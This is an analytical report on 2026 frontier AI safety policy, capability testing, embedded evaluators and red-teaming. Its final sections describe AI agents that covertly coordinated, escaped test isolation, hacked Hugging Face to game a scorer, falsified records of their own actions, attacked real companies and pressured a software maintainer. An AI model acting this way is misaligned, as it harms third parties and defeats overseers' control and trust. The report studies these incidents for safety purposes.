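By September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it built an attack that could take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

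Evidence like this is much clearer than anything Anthropic had about biology. An attack on a browser either works or fails, and testers can check it on a computer within days. To learn whether a beginner can make a pathogen, researchers need people, a laboratory and months of work, and for safety must use a harmless substitute. This difference probably explains why OpenAI could settle its doubts in under a month and Anthropic could not.

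OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Under the terms it had set out on 1 September, only a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity functions at first. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. Other users would get a version that refused more requests, and accounts that OpenAI considered risky would face stricter limits. Automated monitors would stop the model if it seemed to be doing something unauthorised.

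In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths, to 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would still have about an even chance of getting past the model at least once. The other filters and monitors are meant to catch such a person. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards together were sufficient.

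### Anthropic's delay, November 2026

Anthropic had already paused some training that year after Claude took unauthorised actions, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

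On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer list of measures. The main ones were:

- Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
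- It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved in earlier months. Models already on sale, including two it had released on 9 November, stayed available.

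Amodei said Anthropic delayed training because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The main purpose was to gain time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

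The release pause is closer to what a tier system is meant to do, because Anthropic held back models when a safeguard they depended on fell short. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay by Amodei, which says the company found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei did not name the delayed models or say how long they had been held back.

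Neither measure followed from a published rule. In February, Anthropic had revised its policy to drop its commitment to pause, and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The delays show that a company's leaders can choose to slow down, but they are weaker evidence that risk tiers make them do so.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Using its model, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its other research. Amodei expected smaller experiments to recover some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it.

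The 14-day wait might matter more, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland expected it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up that research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence instead, and found that a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

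These forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland thought the two-to-three-day figure was slightly too low. That figure also measures only one benefit. A developer has to protect a model's weights from the start of training, so six extra weeks of security work could be valuable even if the model's abilities are barely delayed. Anthropic has a clear reason to do that work before January, but outsiders have no comparable estimate of how much safer the weights will be.

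They also can't easily tell whether the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a false claim this public. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" could in principle check.

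Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's share price has many causes, but the rise gives no sign that investors reacted badly to the delay.

### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

With Opus 4 and Astra, both companies took precautions before they knew whether the model had reached the threshold. This makes sense when missing a danger would do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

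A high rate of false alarms does not in itself show that a rule for applying safeguards is wrong. Suppose safeguards for a model cost 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them causes 20 units of harm on average. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. Now suppose a company has ten models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Safeguarding all ten costs 10 units, while safeguarding none causes an expected 20 units of harm. The company should therefore safeguard all ten, even though about nine of them will not have needed it.

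If the precaution instead imposes a burden of 5 units, perhaps because it includes a long pause, it is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 25%. "Cannot rule out" does not specify a probability, so a company has some freedom to decide how much doubt is enough. The more burdensome a higher tier is, the more reason the company has to decide that it can rule the danger out.

Anthropic recognised that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Such a declaration would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

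False alarms can disrupt users' legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its ASL-3 measures might sometimes affect legitimate questions. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and might interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but tasks run through the API would stop. False alarms can also increase risk when they hinder people trying to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

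OpenAI applies the same cautious rule to individual alerts inside the company. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An unnecessary pause may waste a few hours of computing, so this rule is easier to follow than one that could delay a whole model.

Precaution also has a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that "we are not sure" was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to accept new burdens. If every new model is too capable for quick tests to clear, the rule will put all of them in the higher tier. The tier would then guarantee minimum protection but no longer help anyone decide which models need the most scrutiny.

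### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies that let them do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. The company must:

- check carefully that the other system really has changed the risks
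- tell the public that it is changing its requirements
- conclude that the change would add little to the overall danger
- keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The argument for letting OpenAI loosen its filters when a rival's model is unprotected relies on marginal risk. If attackers can already get the same help from the rival's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model may prevent few attacks while still frustrating honest users. The argument is reasonable for one company at one moment, but it can go wrong when several companies use it. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stop only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Another company could then cite both models to justify weakening its own filters. Each change might add little risk, but attackers would end up with several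 weakly protected models, and strengthening the first rival's filters would no longer solve the problem.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI harshly overall but mostly approves of this clause. It doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival, but argues that promising to announce the change and share supporting information is better than lowering standards quietly. It also argues that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

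Anthropic's policy has had an escape clause since 2023. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version of the policy so that the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment to pause was unconditional.

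Before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy began with strict requirements that the company could relax if rivals fell short. The new policy begins with less demanding promises, and Anthropic will do more if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite did not weaken any safeguards already in place. If a decision to go ahead depends partly on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report.

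Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective-action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly produce a bad result for everyone. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

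A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with numbers. If there is an 80% chance that things go well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with someone else in the lead, Anthropic makes the world more dangerous by stopping alone. This conclusion depends entirely on the gap between the two figures, which nobody can measure and which a company's leaders have an incentive to overestimate. A rival's leaders could believe the same about their own company. Both companies would then keep racing, even if slowing down together would raise the chance of a good result to 90%.

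The main objection is that a tier isn't a limit if developers can relax it in response to competition. A safety limit should depend on how dangerous the model is, and a competitor's weak safeguards don't make the model less dangerous. Pressure from competitors is also strongest when a pause would hurt the developer most, so the clause is most likely to apply when the limit matters most. Laboratories registered with the Federal Select Agent Program can't relax their containment just because another laboratory has.

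Williams and Freund thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have sent governments a stronger warning than a published report could. They were less worried than others about the change, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They came to view the new policy more favourably, particularly because it requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which they thought would make the company more transparent. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would probably break.

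They are right to prefer honesty, but an honest policy can still be weak. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for weeks in 2026 with competitors close behind, so short delays are evidently possible despite competition. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. The collective-action argument is much stronger for a delay of a year or more. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which no company could manage alone.

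In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions to slow down. If a rule applied to every developer and outsiders could check compliance, companies would have much less reason to make their limits depend on their rivals.

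## How much red-teaming each tier calls for

Developers place a model in a tier by testing it, and some tests take far more time and people than others. A model can answer a set of biology questions in a few hours. The largest published trial of whether models help beginners in a laboratory ran for eight weeks with 153 participants. No developer could run a trial like that on every model, so a tier system needs rules about when a quicker test is enough.

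### Six ways to test a model

The last column of the table is a rough judgement about when each test is worth its cost.

| Test | Cost | What it can show | When it is worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | A few hours of computing, once someone has written the questions | What the model knows, compared with experts and earlier models | For every new model |
| Probing by experts | Days or weeks of scarce specialists' time | Whether the model's advice is sound, and which tricks get past its safeguards | When the model scores near expert level on the question sets |
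| Long agent tasks | Computing, plus engineers to build the tasks and isolate the machines | Whether the model can finish a dangerous job on its own | When the model can use tools for hours with little supervision |
| Testing a version without refusals | Little extra money, but strict security | What the model could do for someone who removed its safeguards | When refusals could hide a dangerous ability, or thieves might want the weights |
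| Uplift trials | Months of work, dozens or hundreds of participants, sometimes a laboratory | Whether people achieve more with the model than without it | When the model may be near a threshold and the next tier's safeguards are expensive |
| Outside testers with deep access | Several people for weeks or months, and some risk to the company's secrets | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions | In the top tiers, where a company's mistake would do the most harm |

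Developers rely heavily on question sets. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the biology tests in model cards, the documents companies publish about their models, and found that question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Question sets are the only tests that make it easy to compare models over time and between companies, and readers can look at sample questions to see what a score means. But a high score doesn't show that a beginner could use the knowledge.

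If a model refuses to answer, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version with its filters switched off or its refusal training removed. That test better estimates what a thief with the weights could get from the model, while a test of the public version shows what an ordinary user could get.

An expensive test is worth running only if the result could change what the developer does. In the earlier example, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes 20 units of harm. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the model is dangerous. If effective safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit, the developer should simply install them, and even a perfect test would save only 0.75 units on average. If the burden is 5 units, a perfect test is worth up to 3.75 units. This helps explain Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

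Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, testing the same ability again adds little. The developer learns more by attacking its own safeguards and checking whether the model has reached the next threshold.

### How existing rules set the depth and timing of tests

Anthropic's 2024 policy matched the testing to who would use the model. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, the company had to red-team it intensively before general release to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. Trusted users could have a version with fewer safeguards if vetting, access controls and monitoring gave equivalent protection. This makes sense because a company can watch a few hundred known scientists much more closely than millions of strangers. The vetting is critical, though, because an impostor would face weaker defences.

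The same policy had two triggers for retesting, a fourfold rise in effective compute and six months of accumulated improvements, and the pace of progress determined which came first. At the ordinary pace in Anthropic's illustration, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If that pace doubled, the fourfold rise would take less than four months. A company that tested only every six months would then let effective compute grow ninefold between tests.

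Anthropic now uses a schedule and its own judgement to decide when to publish risk analyses. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of deciding that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The company says it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

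Anthropic's plans still call for deeper testing of models that could automate AI research. For these, it aims to make its own red-teamers better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It also plans adversarial tests of its methods for auditing a model's behaviour. It doesn't promise a more demanding kind of test for models that could help create new kinds of weapon.

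The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), leaves more to the developer. It sets seven voluntary objectives, including measuring misuse risk before a model's release and monitoring misuse afterwards, which developers are to meet in proportion to the marginal risk. *Managing Misuse Risk* warns that question sets that are easy to run may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm, which is a reason to use them for screening and follow up the worrying results. It also warns that developers may lack the time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge to imitate a real attacker.

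The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily adopt to show they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points during development, such as a set amount of training compute, and make a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process or they can't find anyone qualified. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, which is ample for question sets and expert probing but too short for an eight-week laboratory trial.

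### Biology tests, from planning exercises to the laboratory

Researchers have tried most of these methods on biology, with results that depend heavily on the method.

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest published a RAND exercise in which small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Experts then judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Models were much weaker then, so the exercise is useful mainly as an early example of the method.

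A year later, question sets gave a more worrying result. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

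Zhang and colleagues then tested whether beginners could make use of such models. They gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long computer task, either with models or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Those working with models could use several of the leading ones from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

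People with access to the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that had expert scores, beginners with models beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the beginners. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

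All of that work took place on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the test in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off.

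Participants worked in a BSL-2 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they made was a kind that researchers use in gene therapy. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

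| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The second is just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The third is significant (P = 0.025), but it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The group with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

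The models were least useful where beginners needed exact technical details. To assemble DNA, participants had to analyse genetic sequences and order the right materials, but the models often gave them incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people who used the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed they were missing out.

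The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virus builders. But it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter, because so few people in either group finished. With five successes in the internet group, the group with model access would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

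The gap between a fourfold gain on a computer and no clear gain in a laboratory suggests that developers should not treat a high score as proof that a model gives attackers much uplift, and that they need laboratory trials to measure the uplift. But these trials can be slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last session. Smaller trials are quicker but may be inconclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with OpenAI's o1 model, had too few participants for a statistically significant result, though watching people work with the model revealed points where controls might hinder misuse without blocking legitimate work.

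### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

A model fails a safety test if the testers find danger, and that finding can be close to proof. OpenAI's testers, for example, established that Astra could find and exploit unreported flaws in a browser engine by watching it do so. When testers find no danger, the model passes, but this may only mean that they did not find the right approach.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer's test detects a dangerous model 60% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 75%. If it passes, the chance falls only to about 10%. A second pass would help much less than the first if both tests missed the same dangers.

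The most common blind spot is poor elicitation, which means that testers don't get the model to do its best. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners using similar models, so the beginners weren't using all of the models' abilities. Someone may also invent a better way to use a model after its release, when the developer has already relied on the earlier test results.

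Question sets also *saturate*, meaning that models score so near the top that the questions no longer distinguish between them. A fail, meaning a score high enough to raise concern, is then weak evidence too, because a harmless model would also fail. Anthropic's quick biology tests had roughly this problem. The only remedy is to write harder questions or move to a more realistic and expensive test.

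Models may also suspect that they are being tested. Earlier joint work by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found that this awareness affects how models behave, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic will not guarantee that it can always make a strong argument that its models will not commit sabotage, partly because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The problem is worst in tests of whether a model behaves well when it could do harm, since a model that suspects a test may behave well only during it. An uplift trial is probably less vulnerable because a beginner's questions over eight weeks look much like ordinary use.

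A developer can make a passed test stronger evidence by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, giving the testers more time and computing power, and reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. It can also check what the model did during training and everyday work inside the company, where there was no test to detect. Outsiders can do that only if the company gives them access.

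### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that companies use internally long before release. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which a tester can't learn from the model alone.

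In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information from its reports but can't veto the reports.

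METR's first report from this work examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 working hours, compared with up to 24,000 hours of participants' time in the laboratory trial. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but took no payment.

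METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. A doubled rate of progress is one of the tests for Anthropic's automated-research threshold. METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks, so its estimate suggests that Anthropic is close to the threshold but doesn't establish whether it has crossed it.

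In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a note that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Without deep access, someone reading only the public version could not have known how close the company was to a factor of 2.

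Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say this and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the missing information. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

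OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would start embedded assessments with four organisations. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. The table draws on Apollo Research's announcement, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

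| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish findings |
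| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; unpaid; may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

None of the four is studying whether models help people make weapons. The limits on publication could also hide important findings. If Transluce finds that a model used only inside OpenAI deceives its overseers, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report, but not the public. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm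 it, Apollo can at least say so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that a released model belongs in a higher tier.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those two need approval for each employee they talk to. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not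 comparable to an employee's, though it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

A more basic objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its size may be less of a problem now, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

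METR's record gives some reason to trust its candour. In May 2026, months before its staff began working inside Anthropic, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. But candour doesn't give METR any power over what Anthropic does next. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government backing and a bank can't send them away. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that if evaluators' findings have little influence on real decisions, the evaluations "may not amount to much".

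## When red-teaming is itself dangerous research

To find out how much harm a model could do, testers may switch off its safeguards, train it to behave badly, or collect dangerous answers from it. This resembles gain-of-function research on pathogens. The comparison became more pressing in 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations in at least six incidents during testing.

### How far the gain-of-function comparison goes

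The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* defines AI gain of function as the ability of AI systems to do things "no sane person wants them to do". One commenter preferred a narrower definition that singles out specific dangerous functions, such as finding unknown flaws in software, the way biologists single out transmissibility.

Testing such functions can create hazardous information, such as working attacks, effective jailbreaks or accurate answers about pathogens. Until the flaws were fixed, criminals could have used the browser attacks that Astra developed in OpenAI's tests. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information (AISI). The result helps officials judge whether restricting access to those tools works,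 but detailed instructions for rebuilding them would help people get round the restrictions.

Testers may also make the model itself more dangerous. Retraining a model is closer to gain of function than switching off a filter, which gives the model no new abilities and is more like taking a microbe out of its safety cabinet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment), attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

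That experiment gave Anthropic evidence that cheating during training can make a model willing to do much worse things, which would be hard to show without making such a model. The forum post raises the same objection to a ban on creating dangerous functions, since nobody could then test a defence against one before the defence is needed. Defenders of virus research make a similar argument. Anthropic limited the danger by having another language model simulate every tool, so the retrained model never operated a real computer.

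The comparison is weakest for the remaining hazard, that a test escapes its setting. A virus can leak from a laboratory, but it doesn't look for a way out. An agent in a hacking test has instructions to get past obstacles, which can include the barriers meant to contain the test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The trouble began in May, when agents that the company meant to keep apart during training started leaving messages for one another in a shared software service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led staff to the improvised message board on 27 June, but they decided that the test did not need to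 stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

The agents soon had a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days, and that about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They later gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

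The agents were trying to cheat on a test that was partly impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already worked out the answer they needed to submit, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

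METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they described these agents as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions.

OpenAI has since put more barriers between risky tests and the internet. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken. Teaching them this matters because OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. A review of the test alone would have missed the source of these behaviours.

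### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic disclosed a fourth on 9 September, after finding transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious (Anthropic).

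All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
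| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

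The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 such tests would expect about four harmful runs. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, but by September it had changed its mind. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the target was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

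AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. AISI had deliberately left internet access open because a real attacker would have it. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. That model went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

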